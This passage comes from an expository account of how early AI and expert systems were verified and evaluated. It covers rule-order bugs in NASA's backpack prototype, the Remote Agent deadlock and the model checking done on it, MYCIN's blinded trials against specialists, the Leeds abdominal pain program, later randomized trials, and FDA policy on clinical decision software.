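| More than one command | 1 | It reported normal operation without testing anything |
| One command, both sides healthy | 1 | Correct |
| One command, suspect side passes in backup mode, other side fails | 2 | It reported a joint failure too early, then recovered correctly |
| One command, any other combination of faults | 6 | Correct |

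A thruster that fires without a command from the pilot is plainly faulty, but the prototype's rules for this case sent the program into the endless loop.

The silent failure with several commands was more dangerous. The documentation stated the assumption that only one command would arrive at a time, but the code didn't check it. Each test rule looked for one particular command together with the wrong thrusters, so when two commands arrived, no rule matched. The program treated the absence of a reported fault as a pass. The real backpack accepted a rotation and a movement together, so a pilot who turned while moving forward would have received a clean report whatever the thrusters were doing. Rushby and Crow argued that a program should at least check its basic assumptions and not appear to work normally when they fail.

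Path testing aims to run every route through a program, so they had to decide what a route through a rule base is. In a conventional program, an "if" statement shows what happens when a test succeeds and when it fails. In this rule base, none of the test rules fired when a side passed its backup test, so the record of the run went straight from "side A is suspect" to "side A is good" without showing the pass.

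The designers of EVA, the Lockheed set of checking tools, had proposed a diagram that joins two rules whenever the conclusion of one matches a condition of the other. This diagram was useless here because nearly all the rules shared the same few facts, so it would have connected almost everything. Rushby and Crow also required that the conditions of the two rules not contradict each other. Their diagram of side A's recovery procedure then had twelve routes. The program could follow four of them, the same four expected from the functional classes, but could not follow the other eight.

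They inspected the eight impossible routes because errors were likely there. Two existed because the developers had used separate facts for "side A is good" and "side A has failed", when one fact and its negation would have been enough. The others appeared because the diagram left out background knowledge, such as the assumption that only one side can be suspect at a time. The failures in the table had already shown up, so the path analysis mainly confirmed the functional tests and pointed to untidy code.

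### Why the order of the rules mattered

The worst fault did not show up in testing. Once the program had flagged side A as suspect, two kinds of rule could fire. Test rules compared the thrusters with the table and recorded a failure if they disagreed. A concluding rule marked the side as good if no rule had recorded a failure. The program gave the right answer only if the test rules fired first.

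CLIPS lets a developer give rules a priority, called salience. The developers had used eight levels of salience but gave the test rules and the recovery rules the same one. The CLIPS manual explicitly guaranteed no particular order for rules of equal salience. The version in use happened to favor rules that came earlier in the file, as the test rules did. When Rushby and Crow moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules and simulated a side A that was faulty in both modes, the program marked side A as suspect, never tested it, and declared it good.

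They found this when an attempt at verification failed. *Formal verification of AI software* (Rushby and Whitehurst, 1989) had introduced approximate semantics, a simplified account of what a rule program does. It leaves out how the engine chooses between eligible rules, so anything proved with it should hold for every choice. Rushby and Crow tried to use it to show that the prototype followed its recovery procedure, but could not. The program should have gone wrong according to their reading of the rules, yet it mostly worked in the tests. They could explain the difference only after experimenting with CLIPS itself.

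The ONCOCIN checker had to account for rule order to avoid false alarms. Here, ignoring the order exposed a real dependence on it that the developers had not noticed. A checker should account for rule order only if the engine guarantees that order. ONCOCIN's engine did, but the CLIPS order could change with the next release.

Rushby and Crow suggested a test mode for CLIPS that would put rules of equal priority in random order. If one test rule and the concluding rule were the only two eligible, about half of the runs would give the wrong verdict, so a tester would see the fault almost at once.

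### A hundred lines of BASIC

Rushby and Crow came to think that the prototype was an ordinary step-by-step procedure written as rules. To test this, they rewrote it in BASIC, a simple conventional language, leaving out the tank and thruster checks. The rewrite took about 100 lines, compared with 1,467 for the corresponding 97 rules, not counting comments and blank lines.

Most of the difference came from repetition. About 72 rules performed the same comparison for different commands and thrusters, which a language with subroutines can express once. Copying a rule dozens of times also leads to errors. The rules for commands from the gyroscopes should all have required the automatic attitude hold to be on, but the four for a positive roll required it to be off. Rearranging the thrusters would also require engineers to edit a large share of the rule base.

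The comparison somewhat favors the BASIC version, because Rushby and Crow wrote it after months of other people's work had settled what the program should do, and they did not verify all of its thruster settings. But the BASIC version explicitly rejects multiple commands, which the rules let through without warning.

Advocates of rule-based languages claimed that people could understand the rules without knowing how the engine executed them. Rushby and Crow called this "a dangerous delusion" and quoted a 1990 conference paper according to which maintainers could change rules without worrying about the order of execution. Rushby and Crow were fairly sympathetic to the developers, who had apparently assumed that earlier rules fire first, since every run on the developers' version of CLIPS would have confirmed that assumption.

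It is less clear how far the findings extend to other expert systems. Rushby and Crow insisted that the prototype was hardly AI, because it looked up answers in a table and followed a fixed procedure, with none of the search guided by rules of thumb that they considered typical of expert systems. They accepted that this made it a poor choice for CLIPS and that rule order usually matters little in problems that suit rules. But most of the examples in the standard CLIPS textbook were similarly step-by-step, and Rushby and Crow suspected that other NASA expert systems were too. They recommended that NASA re-examine every rule-based program intended for critical use and consider rewriting those that did not need rules, though one prototype is not enough to tell how many such programs there were.

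### Counting words in the same rules

Other researchers tried out checking methods on the backpack's rules. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes how Lockheed ran EVA on them. According to Stachowitz and colleagues, EVA's design included checks of structure, logic, omissions and control.

NASA's *First CLIPS Conference Proceedings* (1990) describes a much simpler method, which started with counting words. The analyst used a text editor and almost no knowledge of CLIPS or spaceflight. The word "thrusters" occurred 40 times and "thruster" once, in a rule that should have had the plural. Because CLIPS treats the two words as unrelated, that rule recorded a fact that no other rule would match. The rule names revealed another slip. Side A had one fuel rule ending in "grt" and one ending in "lss", while side B had two ending in "grt".

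The analyst then counted which conditions occurred together. "Attitude hold off" appeared in 53 rules, and 49 of them also had "no gyroscope command". The four exceptions were the faulty roll rules, which Rushby and Crow also found. This worked because the backpack was symmetrical. Roll, pitch and yaw should all have had the same pattern of conditions, so a count that broke the pattern suggested a faulty rule.

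Counting also showed that no rule covered attitude hold being on while the gyroscopes were off. As a result, when Rushby and Crow supplied that senseless combination in one logged test, together with two simultaneous commands and a faulty set of thrusters, the prototype reported both sides as on and raised no alarm.

The method gave at least one false lead. "Cea-a-b" and "cea-coupled" looked like two names for the same failure of the control electronics, but the analyst concluded that they meant different things. Rushby and Crow found a different problem, that the program recorded both facts but never used either. The analyst also could not check whether B1 and F3 were the right thrusters for a pitch, because the rule base came without a geometric model of the backpack. Word counts are the same whatever order the rules are in, so they could not have revealed the dependence on CLIPS.

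### How the Remote Agent worked

Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998, was a probe for trying out new technology. Controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed commands. For the Remote Agent experiment they sent goals, and the software on board worked out how to achieve them about 60 million miles from Earth. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, describe its three parts:

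- **The planner** turned the goals into a schedule of activities.
- **The executive** broke each activity down into commands and issued them to the rest of the spacecraft.
- **The diagnosis system**, based on a program called Livingstone, monitored the spacecraft's health and worked out what had failed.

If a camera's power switch stuck, the diagnosis system would report this to the executive. The executive would then ask the diagnosis system for a simple remedy, such as sending the command again. If that did not work, the executive would ask the planner for a new plan that achieved the goals as far as possible without the camera.

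Testers had far more to cover with this design than with the backpack. Its behaviour depended on the goals, any faults, everything that had happened earlier and the timing of several activities at once. The test computers most like the one on the spacecraft were the scarcest, so much of the testing had to run on ordinary workstations. Menzies and Pecheur mention a year of extensive testing. McHale, reporting on the flight for a trade magazine, quotes Muscettola of the experiment team as saying they ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth.

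A spare copy of the software would have given little protection, because both copies would contain the same mistakes and would likely fail in the same situation. Spare hardware is more useful because hardware fails through wear or damage, so a second unit often works when the first has failed.

### Five bugs in the executive

The executive ran many tasks at once as separate threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. The processor can switch threads between almost any two instructions. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each test run tries only one. A tester who repeats the run with the same inputs may get the same interleaving or a different one, and usually cannot choose which.

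Model checking deals with this by searching every reachable state of a simplified model, including every interleaving. If a state violates a stated property, the model checker prints the sequence of steps that led there. In 1997 a NASA team used the model checker SPIN on part of the executive. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes the executive's bottom layer as a special-purpose language called ESL. The team modelled ESL's services for coordinating parallel tasks, translating the code by hand from LISP into SPIN's language and leaving out details that did not affect the properties being checked.

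They found five concurrency bugs, which are errors that depend on how threads interleave. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the developers acknowledged testing would not have found them. In his slides, Pecheur, who worked on the later analysis, more cautiously describes them as hard to find by traditional testing. The bugs were found early, when they still took little effort to fix.

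Pecheur reports that modelling took a month and a half and checking took less than a week. Most of the effort therefore went into deciding what to leave out of the model. A model must have few enough states to search, but removing too much detail may also remove the bug. Menzies and Pecheur add that analysts usually have to revise a model several times before the search finishes with a useful result, and that stating the properties in formal logic can require scarce mathematical expertise.

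The bugs were fairly ordinary. Visser, Havelund and colleagues attribute them in *Model Checking Programs* to programming mistakes, such as forgetting to put code in a critical section, a stretch of code that one thread must finish before any other thread may touch the same data. Designs rarely include this much detail, so a review of the executive's design could easily have missed the errors.

### The deadlock in flight

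The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11 a.m. on 17 May 1999. It froze on 18 May because two threads in its executive had deadlocked, each waiting for the other. Visser and colleagues trace the deadlock to a missing critical section.

Two simplified threads illustrate this kind of error. They coordinate through a signal with a counter. Sending the signal adds one to the counter and wakes any thread waiting for the signal. Before going to sleep, a thread compares the counter with the last value it read, to check that it has not missed a signal.

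1. Thread 1 reads the counter. The value has not changed, so thread 1 is due to go to sleep until the next signal.
2. Before it can do so, the computer switches to thread 2.
3. Thread 2 sends the signal. The counter goes up, but no thread is asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
4. Thread 2 goes to sleep until thread 1 replies.
5. The computer switches back to thread 1, which has already made its comparison and goes to sleep.

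Thread 1 is now waiting for a signal that thread 2 has already sent, and thread 2 is waiting for a reply that thread 1 will never send. If thread 1 made the comparison and went to sleep within one critical section, thread 2 could not send its signal between them. Without one, the fault appears only if the switch falls in the very short gap between steps 1 and 5. In the Remote Agent, this timing never occurred in about 3,000 runs on Earth but did occur on the second day in space.

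Once the team understood the bug, they judged it safe to continue without changing the software. On Friday 21 May they had the Remote Agent generate a new plan and let it fly the probe for six more hours. McHale reports that these six hours, together with the 29 from the start of the week, met all of the experiment's objectives. NASA could accept the risk partly because the experiment was short and controllers were watching. A freeze would have been harder to accept during a planetary encounter, with no time to wait for a reply from Earth.

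Pecheur describes a weekend exercise to find out whether verification could have caught the deadlock. One group picked out suspect sections of the executive's code. Another group modelled them in Java and searched the models using SPIN and Java PathFinder, a NASA model checker for Java programs. They found the bug, which was the same as one of the five from 1997. Visser and colleagues explain that programmers had later introduced the same error into a sibling module.

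This is good evidence that model checking could find an error that a year of testing had missed. But the team had already found the same kind of error in 1997, and the project still flew with a copy of it in a new module. The SPIN analysis covered only the code modelled at the time. To protect the new module, somebody would have had to model it too, or search all the code for the same pattern. The weekend group also knew that a deadlock had occurred and roughly where to look, which nobody working before the flight could have known.

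Repeating a month and a half of manual modelling after every change is hard to justify, so NASA researchers tried to reduce the work. Java PathFinder can search a compiled Java program without a separate model. The Remote Agent's executive would still have needed translation because it was written in LISP.

Another method was to get more information out of each test. Some monitoring programs look for suspicious patterns in a run that ends normally. If one thread locks file X and then file Y, while another locks Y and then X, a deadlock is possible even if none occurred in this run. The pattern can also be harmless, so the warnings need checking. Menzies and Pecheur describe a monitor used on the controller of K9, an experimental planetary rover, which had 35,000 lines of C++. For every test plan, the researchers derived properties that a correct execution must satisfy, and a tool called EAGLE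 checked them as the controller ran. They found a potential deadlock, two threads using the same data without protection, and a flaw in how the controller interpreted plans. The plan interpretation flaw also occurred in field tests before anyone fixed it.

### Checking the planner's plans

The planner was hard to test for a different reason. Testers could see all of its output, but each test could produce a different long schedule of overlapping activities, which was tedious to check by hand. Martin Feather and Ben Smith, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a separate program to check the schedules.

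They could do so because the planner's knowledge was readable. Its model listed constraints on activities, such as a rule that the probe must hold still while the camera takes a picture. Feather and Smith's program turned such constraints into checks and ran them on every finished plan. It served as a test oracle for everything the constraints covered. Like the balance check on AALPS's cargo plans, it could be much simpler than the program it checked.

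The checker could catch a planner that ignored one of its constraints, but not a constraint that the engineers had left out, because both programs worked from the same list. If nobody had written that the camera must warm up before use, the planner might schedule a picture too early and the checker would approve it. Engineers still had to read plans to find omissions, but they no longer had to check that the plans met the listed constraints.

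An automatic oracle made it practical to run many tests, which left the question of which ones to run. The planner's testers used pairwise selection, which picks a small set of tests that together include every combination of values for any two settings. Three yes-or-no settings have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Engine running at the start | Picture requested | Camera switch stuck |
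|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. For ten yes-or-no settings, six tests can cover every pair of values, while testing every combination takes 1,024.

The method assumes that most faults need only one or two particular settings to appear. No test in the table answers yes to all three questions, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three. The contradiction between the cooling rules in the previous section was such a fault, because it needed three facts at once. Pairwise selection also doesn't help with deadlocks, because a tester controls the inputs but not when the computer switches threads.

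### Searching the diagnosis models

Livingstone, too, kept its knowledge separate from the program that used it. Its model described each spacecraft component by its modes. A valve might have four (open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed). The model also described the flow each mode allowed and the commands or faults that led from one mode to another. Livingstone compared the model's predicted readings with the real ones and looked for a set of modes that explained any difference.

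Livingstone models describe states and the changes between them, which is almost what a model checker needs. Pecheur and Reid Simmons translated these models into the language of SMV, a model checker also used on digital hardware. Menzies and Pecheur cite this as an example of how AI software can be easier to model check than conventional code, because the engineers have already written an abstract model and the analyst has to adapt it only slightly. Producing such a model of the executive had taken a month and a half.

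Fifty valves with four modes each have 4^50 possible states, or about 10^30, which is too many for a program to list one at a time. SMV instead uses logical formulas to represent whole sets of states. For example, the formula "valve 7 is stuck open" covers a quarter of all the states. The search then works on these formulas, which often stay small even when the sets they describe are enormous, though this isn't guaranteed.

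An engineer could use such a search to check whether some sequence of commands restores fuel flow after any single valve sticks. If none does, SMV can give a counterexample that shows which valve sticks and in what circumstances. The engineer then has to decide whether the model is wrong or the spacecraft has this weakness.

A positive answer applies only to the model. Livingstone could still reason wrongly from a correct model, or too slowly to be useful. A model could also differ from the hardware, as the backpack prototype's did. Its developers had assumed that the two sides could share information about their condition, but according to Rushby and Crow, the real unit apparently had no way to do this. Even a complete search of the prototype's model would have relied on the same assumption.

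## How was a medical expert system judged against doctors?

MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Specialists who read the same facts prescribed different drugs, so the Stanford team had no table of correct answers to test MYCIN against. The engineers who tested the backpack software could look up which thrusters a command should fire.

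*The Problem of Evaluation*, the team's account of its own studies, describes two possible test oracles: the actual outcome, such as the organism the laboratory eventually grows or the patient's recovery, and the opinion of specialists who have the same information as the program. The team chose the specialists because outcomes don't reliably show whether advice was sound. For example, MYCIN might reasonably recommend drugs against the four most likely organisms, and the culture might then grow a rare fifth that no specialist expected. Patients also sometimes die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong drug. By the team's standard, MYCIN was correct whenever it agreed with the specialists, even if they were all wrong.

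Doctors may ignore an expert system's good advice, and patients may do no better even when doctors follow it. A hospital therefore needs separate measurements of the system's accuracy on cases, its effect on doctors and its effect on patients. Most early evaluations measured only accuracy.

### Two studies that ended at 75%

In the earliest formal study of MYCIN, reported in Edward Shortliffe's 1974 dissertation, five Stanford specialists and trainees reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. They approved of just under 75% of it. MYCIN's developers had wanted at least 90% approval before offering it for clinical use, but they did not know what rating a human specialist would get.

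The judges knew they were rating a computer and seemed to be stricter because of it. They also complained that they could not get a feel for the patients from a printout of MYCIN's questions. All of them worked at the hospital where the team had developed the program.

A second study used ten judges, five of them from other centres, and gave them the patients' charts. Approval was again about 75%. Some judges took more than a year to return their forms, despite a small fee. The judges still knew that the advice came from a computer, and one objected that it could not adequately assess how sick the patient was, which a doctor could judge only by seeing the patient. A human consultant working from the same chart would have had the same limitation, but neither study included one for comparison.

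### Ten prescribers and eight judges

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) added human prescribers and hid who had written each prescription. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten past patients from a county hospital's records, all with hard-to-diagnose meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The set had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous cases, with at most three viral.

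The researchers summarized what was known about each patient before treatment began. They ran MYCIN on these summaries without modifying it, and gave the same summaries to five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The human prescribers could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

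Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the prescriptions. They saw the ten prescriptions for each patient in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. The researchers asked each judge to write down their own treatment, then to rate every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. Either of the first two ratings counted as acceptance. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each judge on each case.

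| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases accepted by at least five judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
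| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good. This does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists, because the result could reflect other differences in the table, where the widest gap is between MYCIN and the student. The results support the claim that MYCIN's advice on these cases was about as acceptable as the best specialists' advice.

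MYCIN's 65% was lower than its rating in the earlier studies, but the infection was different and the cases were deliberately hard. Stanford's own specialists averaged 55.5% on the same test, so the team's 90% target had probably been unrealistic for anyone.

In the three cases where MYCIN's prescription was not accepted by a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one case, four judges had also chosen penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. In the other two cases, most judges preferred a combination of drugs.

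The last column of the table shows, in hindsight, whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that was eventually found. MYCIN's choices would have worked in every case, as would those of the doctors who had treated the patients, but prescribing many drugs at once makes it easier to do well on this measure. Those doctors gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of these, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs can have toxic effects and encourage further infections, so a prescriber could do well on this measure and still treat patients badly.

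Yu and colleagues kept the sample small, at ten cases, because every judge had to study each patient and rate 100 prescriptions. The written summaries made MYCIN's task easier than it would have been on a ward, because somebody had already examined the patient and decided which findings were worth recording. A busy doctor might enter the wrong facts or leave some out. Yu and colleagues argued that MYCIN could cope with some omissions. In one case a purple rash pointed to meningococcal meningitis, but even if nobody had entered the rash, MYCIN would have treated for the disease because of the patient's age and spinal fluid results.

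The team also used the meningitis cases to test how much MYCIN depended on its certainty factors. Two researchers varied these numbers over a wide range, and MYCIN's recommendations barely changed. At least on these cases, MYCIN did not have the problem Johnson warned about, in which a small change in a certainty factor can drastically alter an expert system's output.

### Agreement beyond chance

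Judges can agree often by luck. Suppose two judges each rate 100 prescriptions, with these invented results:

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Judge A rejects | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A and B agree on 70 of the 100 prescriptions. But if A had accepted 60 at random and B 50 at random, both would have accepted about 30 (0.6 × 0.5 × 100) and both would have rejected about 20 (0.4 × 0.5 × 100), so chance alone would give about 50% agreement.

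Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges covered. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Correcting for chance matters most when judges give one answer nearly all the time. Two judges who each accept 90% of prescriptions at random will still agree 82% of the time.

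In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, found that pairs of the eight meningitis judges gave the same verdict on an average of 59.1% of prescriptions. The ratings in the table add up to 428 acceptances out of 800, or 53.5%. If every judge accepted at that rate, chance agreement would be 0.535² + 0.465², or about 0.50, and kappa would be about (0.591 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.18. This is only an estimate, because some judges were more lenient than others, but it is very low for a panel of specialists.

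Letsinger also found that the judges failed to reach a two-thirds majority either way on 53 of the 100 prescriptions. If each judge had accepted 53.5% of prescriptions at random, about 70 would have been left undecided, so the judges shared some standard, though a weak one.

He looked for an explanation of the judges' disagreement that would let the team adjust the scores. Differences in leniency did not explain it, and neither did a few unusual cases or prescribers. Some judges formed clusters, as if they belonged to different schools of thought, but the effect was small. Judges also occasionally contradicted themselves. In 15 ratings they rejected a treatment identical to their own, and in 22 they rated identical treatments differently. Some had apparently considered doses, despite instructions to ignore them.

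Letsinger then scored the judges' own treatments by matching them to prescriptions already in the study and using their colleagues' ratings of those prescriptions. The judges averaged 69.9%, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN. This weakens the claim that MYCIN had outperformed the specialists, but the judges had an advantage. They could look at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own, and the list could easily have reminded them of something.

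Disagreement among judges limits the differences a study like this can detect. If judges agree only by chance, good and bad prescribers get about the same score. The meningitis panel could distinguish most of the specialists from a student, but it would have needed many more cases to distinguish MYCIN from a good specialist.

### Programs that few doctors used

Based on its experience with MYCIN and with planning an evaluation of the chemotherapy adviser ONCOCIN, the Stanford team recommended evaluating expert systems in stages. Developers should test the advice formally, then find out whether the intended users accept the program, then run it for a long period at one site, and only then measure its effects on a large scale. ONCOCIN had a partial oracle because its patients were in experimental treatment programmes with planned doses. Judges could compare its advice with the plan, but would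 again have to rely on opinion where the plan allowed the doctor discretion.

MYCIN's advice had been formally tested. *The Problem of Evaluation* names only one other main example, PROSPECTOR, from SRI International, and reports that essentially no expert system had been formally tested for acceptance by users. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, judged that few if any programs were actively advising doctors.

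By 1994, companies were selling diagnostic programs. That year, in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote 105 difficult case summaries based on real patients. The researchers entered the findings using each developer's own vocabulary, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. This was a much firmer test of accuracy than the MYCIN study because it used ten times as many cases and had a correct diagnosis for comparison.

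The programs found the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. Only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses they listed were relevant, so a doctor reading a list of 20 would typically have to discard 13 or more. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts had considered reasonable. But each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and accepted as relevant.

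Those additions could help a doctor who recognises them, but the irrelevant suggestions could lead a less experienced one to order pointless tests. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for doctors who could tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. Their study measured accuracy, so it could not show which effect would be larger in practice.

### The Leeds program in eight hospitals

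The best early evidence about doctors and patients came from a program that used statistics instead of rules. Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds built it to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. A doctor filled in a form with the patient's symptoms and signs, and the program compared them with records of earlier patients. It then calculated the probability of each diagnosis using Bayes's theorem, a formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

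Doctors' own performance improved markedly and unexpectedly during an early trial in Leeds, according to de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and unnecessary operations also fell sharply. After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their old levels. The researchers suggested that constant feedback and the discipline of giving the computer precise information had helped doctors in the short term.

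Adams, Chan and colleagues then tried the program with more than 250 doctors in eight British hospitals (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986). By then the program drew on data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. They compared 4,075 patients from before its introduction with 12,662 from afterwards, and followed each patient until discharge or death.

| Measure | Before | After |
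|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis matched the final one | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis after investigation matched the final one | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix burst before surgery, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The accuracy figures in the table are for the doctors' diagnoses, so they measure the program's effect on the doctors. Part of the improvement came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients left without a diagnosis by the first doctor fell from 14% to 2%. Definite but wrong diagnoses also became less common. The program's own top diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases where the researchers could check it.

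The fall in burst appendices is stronger evidence that patients benefited, because a surgeon can see whether an appendix has burst, so the result depends less on anyone's opinion of the computer. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The report's summary gives a 22% fall in mortality, but the percentages correspond to about 49 deaths before and 116 after, in a much larger group, and a fall that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34).

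Four of the hospitals tried to separate the computer's effect from that of the forms and feedback introduced with it. They divided 112 doctors into groups that used the forms alone, the forms with the computer, the forms with feedback on their performance, or all three. The paper forms alone, which listed what to ask and examine, raised initial accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%. Adding the computer raised it to 64.8%, and in hospitals that provided all three, accuracy averaged 68% or more. More than half of the gain from forms and computer together therefore came with the forms.

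Adams and colleagues did not assign patients or doctors at random to periods with and without the program, so other changes in the hospitals might explain some of the improvement. They reduced this risk by introducing the program at different times in different hospitals and checking that the patients were similar. They also acknowledged that taking part in a study can change how doctors work. Research assistants also helped, entering the data themselves in almost 30% of the cases where doctors were encouraged to use the computer.

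Hospitals without this support found it harder to keep using the program. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced it on a trial basis in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely after 12 months (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*). In the Adams study, 30% of the doctors who answered a survey had complained that the program took too much time when they were busy.

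### Evidence from randomized trials

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the program, so other changes in a hospital should affect both groups equally. Swiss researchers ran such a trial in four emergency departments and published it as *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (2025). The departments switched in random order between periods with and without a diagnostic program. The patients were adults with abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as general weakness, according to *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, a later analysis of the same data. The researchers followed them for 14 days to see whether the original diagnosis proved correct.

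heise online's *Study* reported that the program did not prevent misdiagnoses. This is a reason to be cautious about any improvement measured only by comparing one period with the next. It does not refute the Leeds results, since the program, patients and doctors were different, and Leeds had also provided forms and feedback.

A program's effect can also vary between hospitals. In *Effect of Clinical Decision Support on Diagnostic Imaging for Pediatric Appendicitis*, Kharbanda, Vazquez-Benitez and colleagues (2021) randomized 17 emergency departments that treated 5,940 children and adolescents with abdominal pain. They measured how often doctors ordered scans. The decision-support tool made no overall difference, although one health system ordered significantly fewer scans for patients at low or moderate risk.

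A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women produced evidence that no early expert system had. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists who used AI with the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the usual practice, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI.

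Screening results can be checked against an oracle, which MYCIN's judges lacked. A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, and some missed cancers come to light before the next screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the program improved detection, and weaker evidence that fewer women had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. It will take longer to learn whether fewer women die.

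### Could a competent human intervene?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had to decide what evidence to require from the developers of such programs. It issued a draft policy on computer products in September 1987 and, according to its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), prepared a general policy statement on software in 1989. The agency held that an expert system could be exempt if its use involved "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", as quoted in *Genetic database software as medical devices*. MYCIN would fit this description because a doctor read its advice and then wrote the prescription, but a program that controlled a drug pump directly would not.

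The exemption in effect made the doctor the test oracle. This is reasonable if the doctor can recognise bad advice, but the MYCIN study gives reason to doubt this. Its judges were meningitis specialists, and they often disagreed with each other about whether a prescription was acceptable. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN would be most useful to doctors with little experience of particular infections, who would also be the least able to catch its mistakes.

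MYCIN could at least justify a recommendation when a doctor asked. *Genetic database software as medical devices* reports the objection that newer algorithms are too complex for reviewers to meaningfully second-guess. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review that also covers generative AI, argues that nominal human oversight is not enough when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, have no time to examine the output or receive too many recommendations.

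This kind of exemption also affects who is held responsible for mistakes. Australia adopted a similar one in 2021, and *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* argues that the doctor's independent role helps shield software developers from regulators' attention. A program can thus avoid scrutiny because a doctor is supposed to check it, even if no one has tested whether doctors check it successfully.

The US Congress put a narrower exemption into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Exempt software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA proposed an interpretation in December 2017. Brennan (2017) presented it as a retreat from regulation in *FDA Backs Off From Regulating Certain Types of Health Software*. The agency issued its final version in September 2022, which the law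 firm Cooley (2023) saw as a move towards more oversight.

The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. To fall outside device regulation, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
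- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, a task close to MYCIN's.

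MYCIN's meningitis advice would probably not qualify, however. The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because the user is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning, and doctors have to treat suspected bacterial meningitis urgently. The Leeds program might fail for the same reason when a patient could need emergency surgery. Software that interprets mammograms remains a device because it analyses images, even if a radiologist checks its results carefully.

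The guidance takes account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used and how the software performed in clinical studies. It adds that some developers may need to test whether users can review the reasoning in practice.

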